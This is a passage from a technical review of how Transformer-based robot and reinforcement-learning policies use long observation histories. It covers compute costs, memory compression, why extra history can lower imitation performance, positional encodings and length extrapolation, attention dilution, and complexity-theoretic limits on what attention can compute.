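This number is an upper limit on how much history the policy can use, and the policy may use less. Information from 3,000 steps ago would have to pass through at least six layers. Gradients don't flow into the stored vectors, so training can't directly adjust what the network stored at an earlier step to improve a later decision. Numpad episodes last 500 steps, according to Ni and colleagues, so a single layer's memory can cover a whole episode. Parisotto and colleagues compared GTrXL with an LSTM but not with shorter-memory versions of GTrXL, so their results don't show how many of the 6,144 steps it used.

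### What a long context costs

A policy can recompute its whole window at every step, as many small robot policies do. Alternatively, it can cache the keys and values of old tokens and process only the newest one. Take a Transformer with four layers, a width of 256 and a feed-forward width of 1,024. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Memo*, trained networks of this size to find objects in simulated houses. If a multiplication and the addition that follows count as one operation, choosing an action with n steps of context takes roughly

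- 2,048 n² + 3.1 million × n operations with recomputation
- 2,048 n + 3.1 million operations with a cache

The first term in each line is attention, and the second is the rest of the network. For each step, the cache holds a key and a value, each with 256 numbers, in each of the four layers. At four bytes per number, that is about 8 kilobytes per step.

| Context length | Scores per head and layer, recomputed | Operations, recomputed | Operations, cached | Cache size |
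|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 51 million | 3.2 million | 0.13 MB |
| 512 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion | 4.2 million | 4.2 MB |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 47 billion | 11.5 million | 34 MB |

Suppose a robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds and its processor can sustain 100 billion operations per second. Recomputing the window takes 0.5 milliseconds for 16 steps, 21 for 512 and 470 for 4,096, so the longest window the robot could recompute in time is just under 500 steps. With a cache, the arithmetic for a 4,096-step window takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

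Real delays are longer, because the processor also has to read the cache from memory. With 32,000 steps of history, Gupta and colleagues measured 74 million operations, 547 MB of graphics memory and a delay of 10.1 milliseconds. That would still fit into the control period if the robot had a suitable graphics processor. Caching also works only if old vectors stay valid when the window moves, which depends on the positional encoding.

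A cache helps less in training. The network has to process long sequences and send gradients back through them, so the computation for attention again grows with the square of the sequence length. Each weight update also makes the cached vectors out of date.

### Compressing old experience

Much of a long history is redundant. Memo divides it into segments of 256 steps and compresses each segment into 32 summary vectors. Later steps can attend to all the summaries and to the observations in the current segment, but not to older observations. The cache still grows, but at an eighth of the rate, reaching 4,000 summary vectors after 32,000 steps. In the same measurement, Memo used 52 MB and took 5.3 milliseconds.

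In the main task, the agent searches for a series of objects in the same house, so it helps to remember what it saw during earlier searches. Gupta and colleagues trained with PPO on sequences of 4,096 steps and tested in unfamiliar houses for 32,000 steps. Memo succeeded 7.5% more often on average than a Transformer with the full history. Both agents improved until about 10,000 steps and then got worse. A Transformer that could attend only to its current search did much worse, which is good evidence that the other two were using experience from earlier searches.

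The full-history agent used ReLIC, a training method that Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues introduced in 2024. It updates the policy frequently during a long run and recomputes the cached history after each update. The title of their paper refers to 64,000 steps of in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent adapts by using its history while its weights stay fixed. Gupta and colleagues consider ReLIC expensive and slow to train. In their experiments, the agent's performance peaked at 10,000 steps, which shows that an agent can receive far more history than it benefits from. But after further training on sequences of 16,384 steps, the agent maintained its performance to at least 32,000, so the earlier peak was not a fixed limit of the architecture.

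More memory sometimes hurt Memo's performance. Doubling the number of summary vectors from 32 to 64 per segment gave the worst results after 6,000 steps, though 16 also did worse than 32. Discarding the oldest summaries slightly improved Memo's performance, whereas discarding the oldest steps sharply reduced the full-history agent's performance.

Memo's training sends gradients through every summary in a sequence. Restricting the gradients to the last two segments made the agent much worse at using old experience. Gupta and colleagues also tried a fixed-size memory that the network rewrites after every segment. This version's success rate on object search was about 5% lower than with accumulated summaries. In a T-maze with a corridor of 2,000 steps, it needed ten times as much training to reach a perfect score, and then couldn't maintain it. The final decision can draw directly on the first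 summary when summaries accumulate, whereas the cue has to be preserved through every rewrite when the memory is rewritten.

A fixed-size memory is still attractive because its cost stops growing. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, built one for agents that learn offline to imitate the learning process of another algorithm. When the recent history fills up, a compression network turns it and the old memory z into a candidate c. A learned gate g then mixes old and new:

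z ← (1 − g) ⊙ z + g ⊙ (c + δ)

Here δ is a small learned correction. The most recent steps stay uncompressed.

A bandit task with an interruption tested the compressed memory. The agent pulls arms 50 times, goes through meaningless steps without reward, and then pulls 50 more times. A Transformer with a short window lost what it had learned and had to explore again. One with a window longer than the training episodes handled interruptions of 50 steps, the length used in training, but did much worse at 100 and 200. The compressed memory worked at all three lengths.

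On simulated manipulation tasks, compression cut the operations per action by 93%. But in the bandit task, the agent with compression needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, plus separate training for the compressor. The long-window Transformer began to outperform the short-window one after 25,000 to 30,000 updates. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation, because gradients have to pass back through repeated compressions.

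*VPWEM* (Lei, Liang et al., 2026) applied compression to imitation learning from camera images. Its policy keeps the two latest frames and summarises older ones in two vectors. No gradients flow back through time, which saves memory and is meant to reduce overfitting. In a 30-trial test where a real robot had to return a roll of tape to its original plate, the success rate rose from 37% to 67%, while the delay per batch of actions rose only from 72 to 79 milliseconds.

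| Method | Learns from | Recent steps kept | Compressed memory | Gradients through old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, Gupta and colleagues | Reward | Up to 256 | 32 vectors per 256 steps, growing | All segments in the training sequence |
| Ma and colleagues | Recorded learning histories | Up to 25–80, depending on the task | 15 or 60 vectors, fixed | Last 5 or 6 compressions in most tasks |
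| VPWEM, Lei and colleagues | Demonstrations | 2 | 2 vectors, fixed | None |

### Why a longer history can lower performance

Lei and colleagues also tested uncompressed context. On a simulated kitchen task, an imitation policy succeeded 46.1% of the time with 4 frames of context, 49.6% with 32 or 64, and 40.4% with 128. Missing information can't explain the drop, because the longest window contained everything in the shorter ones. The time to choose actions rose from 0.17 seconds with 4 frames to 0.72 seconds with 128. Their compressed policy succeeded 58.3% of the time and took 0.22 seconds to choose actions.

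A longer history contains more misleading cues, and the policy's own past actions are a common one. Suppose a demonstrator changes the motor command at one step in twenty. A policy that always repeats its last command would match 95% of the recorded actions but would never start or stop at the right time. Leaving actions out of the tokens doesn't prevent this, because successive images still show how the robot has been moving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in driving, where a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

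The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length. If each step had only two possible outcomes, there would be 1,024 histories of ten steps and over a million of twenty. A hundred demonstrations cover very few of them. Histories that contain mistakes are especially rare because skilled demonstrators seldom fail.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lack of coverage is the main bottleneck in imitation learning. In one simulated task, a robot enters a seven-digit code on buttons that change places between episodes, so it has to remember how many it has pressed. A classifier could predict this number accurately from the policy's features during unseen demonstrations, but much less accurately during the policy's own attempts.

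They then trained the policy to predict the number of presses explicitly. Its predictions improved on unseen demonstrations, but its success rate at entering the code fell from 56% to 19%. It had learned a way of counting that worked only when the robot behaved like the demonstrators. By contrast, the reinforcement learning agents that auxiliary objectives helped earlier trained on histories they had produced themselves.

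Predicting 50 future actions at once, instead of 10, made the features more reliable on the policy's own attempts. This is probably because repeating the last action is a good guess for the next step but a poor one for the fiftieth.

On a real two-armed robot, adding plain history lowered success on two tasks out of four and helped only modestly on the others.

| Task | Current observation only | Plain history | History, also trained to predict past actions | Selected key frames (BPP) |
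|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Scoop marshmallows twice, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

With plain history, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration. BPP avoids much of this by giving the policy only the current observation and a few key frames, such as the moment when the robot opens a drawer. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, picks the frames. Two attempts with different numbers of failed grasps can then look the same to the policy. The average success rate was 22 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's, a relative gain of about 70%. But the vision-language model takes 3 to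 5 seconds to respond, which is too slow to fill gaps in a robot's sensor readings.

### When long histories work

Enough extra data can remove the harm. On the mug task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that the plain-history policy got worse with a few more demonstrations but matched BPP once it had enough.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, studied this more systematically, also in imitation learning. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away, then has to push the block back to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations, long-context policies did worse than short-context ones, even though the task requires memory, but with 48 or 96 they did better.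 In a version where the robot grasps a brick instead, long contexts worked with only 12 demonstrations. Grasping requires less precision, since a gripper a centimetre off-centre can still lift the brick.

The long-context policies that moved the block usually returned it to the correct side. Their main difficulty was pushing the block rather than remembering where it had been.

In another task with little data, longer contexts reduced the prediction error on both the training demonstrations and unseen ones, yet the robot succeeded less often. Covariate shift explains this better than ordinary overfitting, which would have raised the error on unseen demonstrations. Under covariate shift, the policy's small mistakes lead it to situations and histories that no demonstration contains. But each result comes from a single training run, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison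 may be noisy.

The architecture also mattered. Policies that used a Transformer to generate the actions failed in many settings. A convolutional network that used attention only to read the observations worked best. With this design, 92 steps of context and 100 demonstrations, a real robot often succeeded at the marshmallow task. Sobol Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy succeeded 25% of the time, but on a different robot. Some of the harm blamed on long histories may therefore come from the network that processes them.

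When demonstrations are scarce, varying the context length during training helps. Agarwal and colleagues mixed short and long windows, and their long-context policies then did about as well as the best short-context ones.

### Is causal confusion to blame?

A common explanation for the harm is causal confusion, a term from a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. A policy is causally confused if it bases its actions on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them, such as the brake light that comes on when a driver brakes.

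*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) supports this view. It attributes failures to giving the policy every observed variable, and uses a causal analysis to choose what the policy should receive at each step. This improved every algorithm on every task, except for one algorithm that scored zero on the humanoid mazes either way. But removing inputs also reduces the number of different histories, so better coverage of those histories in the training data could explain part of the gain.

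Sobol Mark and colleagues agree that policies learn misleading patterns, but they attribute this to poor coverage and argue that copying past actions is only one such pattern. Agarwal and colleagues point to overfitting and covariate shift, and note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that rejected causal confusion as the explanation and instead blamed covariate shift driven by feedback. They consider the problem unsolved, whether it is called causal confusion or covariate shift.

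These explanations are largely compatible and differ more in the remedies they suggest. A policy can learn to rely on a misleading cue because the demonstrations include few cases where the cue fails, and the harm appears when the policy's own mistakes produce such cases. If past motion predicts the right action in every demonstration, more demonstrations of the same kind won't correct the policy. Both Sobol Mark and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues found that more data helped, which supports the coverage explanation. However, additional demonstrations also tend to be more varied, which can break the misleading pattern.

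A more direct test would give a policy two histories that end in the same situation and call for the same action, but contain different past movements. If the policy's action changes with the past movements, it is copying. Repeating the test with policies trained on more demonstrations would show whether extra data stops the copying or only makes the robot less likely to get into difficult situations.

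### Does this apply to reinforcement learning?

A long history should do less harm when a policy learns by trial and error, because the policy trains on its own histories, including those that follow its mistakes, and repeating a bad action lowers its return. Agarwal and colleagues note that robot policies trained with reinforcement learning often use longer contexts than imitation policies. One walking policy receives the last 66 steps, or two seconds, and also receives the latest four through a separate input.

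Trial and error doesn't completely remove the problem. A policy that learns from a fixed set of recordings, as DeFog does, still depends on which histories they contain. Sensor failures can also produce new histories after training. If a policy has trained only with one-step dropouts, a 20-step outage fills its window with a pattern of missing readings that was absent from its training, and a longer window would contain more of that pattern.

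## How do positional encodings limit the usable history?

To estimate a speed from old readings, a Transformer policy needs information about when each reading arrived. The positional encoding supplies this, but the network only learns to use positions that occur in training. A policy that always receives the last 50 steps uses the same 50 positions every time, but one whose history keeps growing needs length extrapolation, which means working correctly on sequences longer than those in training. Beyond the training length, some encodings fail immediately and others get worse gradually. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because few experiments vary the encoding inside a reinforcement learning policy.

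### Telling a rising reading from a falling one

As the cart example showed, attention by itself can't tell 1.00 m and then 1.10 m from the reverse order. If the next reading is missing, the cart should be at 1.20 m in the first case and 0.90 m in the second. Without a positional encoding or a causal mask, the present token's attention output is the same in both:

output = (eᵃ v(1.00) + eᵇ v(1.10) + eᶜ v(missing)) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)

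Here v is each token's value vector, and the scores a, b and c depend only on the tokens' contents, so swapping the first two tokens only reorders the terms of each sum. Adding layers doesn't help, because every token still has an identical counterpart in the other window. Whatever position the policy infers, it will be at least 15 cm off in one of the two cases.

A causal mask lets the network tell which way the cart is moving if it has at least two layers. In the first layer, the first token attends only to itself, while the second attends to both. With equal weights, attention returns 1.00 for the first token and 1.05 for the second if the cart is moving forwards, but 1.10 and 1.05 if it is moving backwards. In the second layer, the present token can use this difference to infer the direction.

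### Absolute encodings

An absolute encoding adds a vector p(t) to the token at position t. In the sinusoidal version from the original Transformer, the vector has d entries, grouped into pairs:

p(t) = ( …, sin(θᵢt), cos(θᵢt), … ), where θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d)

Each sine-cosine pair rotates as the position increases. With d = 128, the fastest of the 64 pairs completes a turn in about 6 steps and the slowest in about 54,000. For a given k, the code for position t + k is a fixed linear function of the code for t, so, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) points out, the network can potentially learn to attend a certain number of steps back.

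The sinusoidal formula also gives a code for any position. But if training histories are 50 steps long, only 15 of the 64 sine-cosine pairs complete a full cycle, and the others reach new angles at later steps. The code for step 51 is close to the code for step 50, so the policy may still work at first. By step 500, many of the slower pairs are at angles that the network has never learned to interpret.

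A learned encoding replaces the formula with a table, p(t) = E[t], where training adjusts each row of E. The table in RecoverFormer, the push-recovery policy described earlier, has 50 rows, so it has no vector for step 51. Adding rows after training doesn't help, because their contents would be arbitrary.

### Relative encodings

Relative encodings change the attention scores according to the distance i − j between the attending token i and the earlier token j. Transformer-XL, and therefore GTrXL, computes

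score = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·r(i−j) + u·kⱼ + v·r(i−j)

where r is a learned linear map of the sinusoidal code for the distance, and u and v are learned vectors. The first term matches content. The second lets the present token favour certain distances depending on its content, and the last two favour certain content or distances whatever the present token contains. At an untrained distance, r still has a value, but it has the same problem as the sinusoidal code.

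ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", only subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

score = qᵢ·kⱼ − m(i − j)

Each attention head has its own fixed slope m. With m = 0.1, a reading from 50 steps ago gets 0.7% of the weight it would get without the penalty. The penalty suits short gaps, where recent readings are the most useful, but not the T-maze. Even with m = 0.01, a cue from 1,500 steps ago has a penalty of 15, which only a very strong content match could overcome. Distances longer than any in training bring larger penalties, but their effect is predictable because they push the weight towards zero.

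The evidence from language models on how well this works is mixed. In *Fourier Position Embedding* (2024), ALiBi's prediction error didn't rise with length, but its accuracy on a test that needed distant information declined steadily. *Towards Infinite Length Extrapolation* (2026) trained models on windows of 64 to 256 tokens and found that ALiBi's prediction error rose steeply soon after the input exceeded the training window.

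Rotary position embedding (RoPE) turns each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle proportional to its position. The score then depends on position only through the distance:

score = Σₚ |qₚ| |kₚ| cos( θₚ(i − j) + φₚ )

The sum runs over the pairs, |qₚ| and |kₚ| are the lengths of the query and key vectors in pair p, and φₚ is the angle between those vectors before the rotation. The speeds θₚ are usually the same as in the sinusoidal encoding. If a pair has θ = 0.01 and its query and key point the same way before the rotation, the cosine stays above 0.87 at every distance in a 50-step window, so the pair raises the score of a matching key. At a distance of 300, the cosine is −0.99, so the pair lowers that score.

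### Sliding windows and growing contexts

RecoverFormer numbers steps by their place in its window, so the newest observation is always number 50. The model therefore never has to extrapolate to untrained positions, however long the robot runs, but the window excludes everything more than a second old.

A policy that numbers steps from the start of the episode can run out of position vectors even when its context window is short. *PLEX* (2023) calls this numbering a global encoding. *Decision Transformer* (2021) uses one, with a learned vector for each timestep of the episode. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) follows it, with a table of 200 rows for episodes of at most 200 steps. Such a policy would have no vector for step 201, even if it received only the latest 20 steps.

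With relative encodings, a sliding window contains only distances the model saw in training. Relative encodings also make caching easier. A key that RoPE has rotated for step 700 can be reused at step 710, because position affects the attention score only through the distance between the query and the key.

A context that grows to keep old steps can reach positions the model never saw in training. In the navigation experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the full-history agent had reached almost eight times its training range by the end of the 32,000-step test. Memo assigns positions to its summary vectors instead of the steps they replace, so its positions reached only about 4,300. This was still more than five times its training maximum of around 770. Both agents' performance declined late in the test, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to limited length extrapolation. Further training on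 longer sequences helped, which fits that explanation.

Mismatched positions, as well as lost information, may explain why the full-history agent did so badly without its oldest steps. The program kept 6,000 steps but didn't update their position numbers. However, it didn't update Memo's positions either, and Memo coped well with a shortened history.

*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) reported a more encouraging result on the same kind of task. Its agent trained with about 4,000 steps of context, and its success rate stayed above 50% from the 20th search to the 80th in a test of 32,000 steps. Both teams shuffled past episodes during training, so the same experience appeared at different positions. This should make an agent less dependent on exact positions, and the *ReLIC* agent performed worse without shuffling. Gupta and colleagues trained on a new set of object layouts,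 but it is unclear whether this explains why their agent declined.

### When position no longer measures time

Deleting missing frames saves computation, but it can make the remaining readings misleading. Suppose the cart is at 1.00 m, the next two frames go missing, and the cart is at 1.30 m in the frame after that. The readings are 0.15 s apart, so the speed is 2 m/s. If the program deletes the empty frames and numbers the rest consecutively, the readings seem to be 0.05 s apart and the speed looks like 6 m/s.

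One solution is to leave a flagged empty slot for every missing frame, as many of the policies above do. Another is to delete the frame but keep the original step numbers. MSTA, the four-legged robot policy with one token per reading, does this by giving each token a vector for its time step. A policy can also take the length of the gap as an input, much as DeFog does with its vector for the time since the last observation.

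If the sensors run at different rates or messages arrive late, step numbers aren't accurate enough and the encoding needs real timestamps. The sinusoidal formula accepts any number as t, RoPE can rotate by the timestamp, and ALiBi can use a penalty of m(tᵢ − tⱼ). A learned table can't use timestamps directly because it only has rows for whole-number steps.

The units of t also matter. If t is in seconds, even the fastest sinusoid in the encoding advances by only about 3 degrees between control steps 0.05 s apart, so neighbouring steps get almost identical encodings. Measuring t in control steps avoids this and still allows fractional values.

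### Experiments inside policies

Esslinger and colleagues compared positional encodings in a deep Q-network with a two-layer Transformer and a context length of 50. The table gives success rates in percent over five runs, with standard errors.

| Encoding | Grid world with a colour cue | Memory card game | Hallway navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 75.2 ± 7.2 | 89.8 ± 1.9 | 98.3 ± 1.0 |
| Sinusoidal | 83.1 ± 5.0 | 85.5 ± 1.9 | 92.0 ± 3.9 |
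| None | 85.5 ± 3.7 | 70.8 ± 2.8 | 99.0 ± 0.4 |

The positional encoding made a clear difference only in the card game, where the agent has to match pairs of face-down cards. Consistent with this, the learned vectors were all distinct in the card game, but many were nearly the same in the grid world, especially those for positions 20 to 50. The network has a causal mask, so even the version without an encoding had some information about order.

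*Memory Gym* (2023) tested a PPO agent with Transformer-XL on a task that requires it to memorise and carry out a growing list of commands. A GRU did much better, and the positional encoding was one possible cause. The default encoding was sinusoidal and covered the whole episode. When the task had ten commands, lengthening the encoding from 512 steps to 1,024 or 2,048 left the agent able to complete only one or two, possibly because the encodings of neighbouring steps became too similar. But on the endless version of the task, agents with the 2,048-step encoding completed more than ten. Learned and relative encodings brought no notable improvement there, although one of the five runs with relative encoding reached 56 commands and another only 16. A better learning rate schedule helped more, raising the average from 16 commands to 25.

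Policies that learn from recordings also give mixed results. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) learned better without a positional encoding on some simulated robots but needed one in a maze task. On the robots, the network also receives the return still to be earned, which falls as rewards come in and so roughly indicates how much time has passed. Hu and colleagues also left the timestep encoding out of DeFog on these robots. In *Think Before You Act* (2023), whose policy produces text captions between its actions, numbering tokens within the window performed 7% to 16% worse on a hard task than numbering them over the whole sequence. Numbering tokens within a sliding window can therefore lose useful information about how far the episode has progressed.

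Time information had the largest effect in a policy that plans measurements in a simulated drug study. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) found that removing the sinusoidal encoding reduced expected information by 0.35 nats, while replacing the whole Transformer with a feed-forward network reduced it by only 0.03. The feed-forward network had a fixed input slot for each past observation, so it still had information about their order.

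None of these comparisons tests whether a policy works beyond the positions it was trained on. Gupta et al. and Elawady et al. did test this, but they did not compare encodings. An experiment that did both would show how much of the decline in long runs comes from the encoding.

### Extrapolation in language models

The closest substitute is a study of language models, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (November 2026; a different group from DeFog's). They trained models with 345 million parameters on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 512,000. With one token per control step and 50 steps per second, these lengths would correspond to just under three minutes and about three hours.

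They first varied the encoding while using HiLS attention, in which each query attends to the latest 512 tokens and up to 32 selected chunks of earlier text. They then varied the type of attention while using the HoPE encoding, which is RoPE without its slow rotations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had to find one item in a long text.

| Encoding | Attention | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
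|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | HiLS | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | HiLS | 99 | 92 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| T5 | HiLS | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 |
| HoPE | HiLS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| HoPE | Full | 100 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| HoPE | NSA | 89 | 61 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| HoPE | DashAttention | 85 | 71 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

T5's encoding adds a learned value to the attention score for each range of distances between tokens, and all distances beyond a cutoff share one value. It did less well on harder tasks such as following a chain of variables, where its accuracy fell from 81% at 8,000 tokens to 27% at 512,000. HoPE's accuracy fell from 73% to 52% over the same range.

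RoPE's collapse at twice the training length appears to come from rotation angles the model didn't see in training. YaRN, a method that slows some of the rotations and sharpens attention, raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 0% to 100% without retraining. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 71%.

The models without an encoding failed for a different reason. They had learned to infer absolute positions, which a probe could decode from their activations. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the positions became easier to decode, and average accuracy rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. More training had apparently tied the model more closely to the positions it was trained on. A policy with a causal mask and no encoding could have the same problem, and tests at the training length wouldn't reveal it.

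A suitable encoding isn't sufficient. With HoPE and full attention, the attention weights spread over more tokens as the text grows (Hahn's bound, in the next section, concerns a related limit). Their entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over about 1,200. Scaling up the queries at distant positions sharpened attention again and raised accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 1% to 100%. NSA, which selects a fixed number of text blocks, had little change in entropy but still failed because it rarely ranked the block with the answer first.

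These percentages can't predict how a robot policy would perform, because the models tested are hundreds of times larger than most of the policies above, and finding a sentence in a text is closer to remembering a maze cue than to estimating a joint's speed. The problem of untrained angles is more likely to carry over to robot policies, since it follows from RoPE's formula.

### Training on more positions

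A policy can also train on short sequences labelled with large position numbers. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes an earlier method that draws training positions at random from 1 to 2,048, so that training covers every position used in the test. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) uses random fractional positions, which improved length generalization for sinusoidal encodings, RoPE and, to a smaller extent, ALiBi.

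Random positions preserve the order of a robot's readings but not the time between them, which the policy needs to estimate speeds, so it would need the timestamps as a separate input. Adding the same random offset to every position in a window preserves the gaps and trains the policy on large absolute positions, but not on longer distances between readings.

Familiar positions may not be enough for tasks that require more than retrieval. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* also trained LSTMs and five-layer Transformers on short symbol sequences and tested them on longer ones. Of the runs that learned the training lengths, 12 of 19 LSTMs worked on longer sequences, but none of the 19 Transformers did, whether they used RoPE or no positional encoding.

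## What can attention not compute over a long history?

Attention is good at fetching a few old readings, but it has trouble when the answer depends on every step of a long history. Part of the trouble comes from the softmax. Its weights always add up to 1, so each extra step takes some weight from the others, an effect called attention dilution. Suppose one step scores 5 above all the rest. Its weight among n steps is

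e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

which is 0.91 for 16 steps and 0.09 for 1,500. If that step holds a reading of 1.20 m and the other values average 1.00 m, the head returns 1.18 m in the short history and 1.02 m in the long one.

At 1,500 steps, the gap between the scores would have to grow from 5 to 9.6 to bring the weight back to 0.91. Training at that length can teach a larger gap, which is presumably how Transformers remembered a cue for 1,500 steps in the T-Maze. But the learned gap stays the same when the history grows longer than those in training, so the weight falls. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the same decay for attention that depends on relative position. In its trained models, a linear fit to history length explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the inverse of the relevant step's weight.

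### Sharpening attention as the history grows

For attention to concentrate on one relevant step, that step's score must exceed the others by a gap that grows with the logarithm of the history length n, so a common remedy is to multiply the scores by log n. A gap of g then becomes g log n, and the relevant step's weight is nᵍ / (nᵍ + n − 1), which approaches 1 as n grows for any g above 1.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, tested this on a task similar to the T-Maze but without navigation, where a network must report whether the first symbol of a string is a 1. Ordinary Transformers trained on strings of 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Transformers with scaled attention scores were always right, whatever the training length. In machine translation, scaling made no difference when the test sentences were as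 long as the training ones. When the network trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones, scaling raised its score on a standard quality measure from 11.4 to 12.4.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies the logarithm by a learned parameter. This works best in models trained with it from the start, though adding it to an already trained model also helps somewhat.

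Hu and colleagues' November 2026 study of language models is a more demanding test because it added the scaling only after training. The scaling enlarged the queries by just 21% at 64,000 tokens but halved the rise in attention entropy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with scaling.

| Text length | Find one item | Find one item among similar ones | Follow a chain of variables |
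|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 75 → 100 | 4 → 97 | 5 → 18 |
| 64,000 | 1 → 100 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 21 |
| 128,000 | 0 → 98 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 6 |

Sharper attention nearly solved the task of fetching one item but helped much less with the task of combining several items. That task was already difficult at the training length, where the unscaled model got 54% right.

Sharpening every head equally can also be a mistake, because a head that averages ten noisy readings needs its weights spread out, while one that retrieves a single cue needs them concentrated. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for separate scaling in each head for a similar reason. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also considers sparse attention, which removes most tokens before the softmax. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) restores the size of a diluted signal by normalising the output of attention, without changing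 the weights.

A robot policy with a fixed window of 16 steps needs little of this, since it trains and runs at the same length.

### How much can one old reading matter?

Dilution leads to a more general limit. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that changing one earlier input moves a Transformer's final output by at most C/n, where n is the length of the history and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights and number of layers, but not on n.

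The proof starts from the fact that the scores are bounded. If they all lie between −A and A, no step can have a weight above

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1) e^(−A))

and for large n this shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The changed step's own vector may change a lot, but it reaches every other position through a weight of that size. The feed-forward networks can amplify the difference only by a limited factor. With a fixed number of layers, these factors multiply to a constant. The latest observation is exempt, because it has a direct path to the output.

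The constant can be very large, however. With A = 5, one step can still receive 94% of the attention weight in a history of 1,500 steps, and the upper limit on its share falls below 10% only after about 198,000 steps. A robot running at 50 control steps per second would take more than an hour to reach that length. The lemma describes what happens eventually, so it places almost no restriction on attention within the windows that most robot policies use.

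Recurrent networks have no such limit. One input can flip a hidden state, and the flip can last indefinitely.

### From parity to a control problem

Suppose each press of a button switches a valve between open and closed, and the agent observes the presses but not the valve. If the valve starts open, it is open after an even number of presses and closed after an odd number. Overlooking one press, however long ago, reverses the answer. A recurrent network can track the valve with one bit of memory that it flips at every press, whereas an ordinary Transformer must compute from the whole history whether the count is odd.

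This is the parity problem from earlier. Lu and colleagues turn it into a POMDP with a construction that works for every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. For parity, the machine has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

In the POMDP, the hidden state is the machine's state and the current symbol, and the agent observes only the symbol. Symbols appear at random until an end marker, when the agent accepts or rejects the string and earns a reward of 1 if the agent is right. The optimal policy therefore accepts exactly the strings in the language, so any method that can solve every POMDP can also recognise every regular language.

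This shows that some POMDPs are at least as hard as the hardest regular languages, but not that a robot with failing sensors faces one of these POMDPs.

### A limit from the number of layers

Lu and colleagues' first result concerns how many computations a Transformer can do in sequence. Complexity theory describes this with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through, which corresponds to the number of sequential steps when everything else happens in parallel. Three classes of problem matter here, and in all of them the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n:

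- AC⁰ contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output "true" when more than half of their inputs are true. These make counting possible.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with log n, but each gate has only a few inputs.

Each class contains the one before it. Most researchers expect NC¹ to be larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

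A problem is NC¹-complete if solving it in TC⁰ would put all of NC¹ in TC⁰. Lu and colleagues give an example that is equivalent to following a ball under five cups. The symbol 0 moves every cup one place round a ring, and the symbol 1 does the same to the first four cups and leaves the fifth in place. The agent has to decide whether the ball is back where it started. A recurrent network only has to store the ball's current position, which is one of five. A parallel computer can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, but the number of rounds grows with the number of moves, from five rounds for 25 moves to eleven for 1,500.

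The theorem assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that the Transformer stores each number in O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the history. Then, for any fixed number of layers, there is a length at which no such Transformer solves the control problem built from an NC¹-complete language, even if the network's width grows polynomially with n.

The proof uses Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier result that TC⁰ circuits can simulate Transformers of this kind. If such a Transformer solved the cup problem at every length, all of NC¹ would therefore be in TC⁰, which contradicts the assumption.

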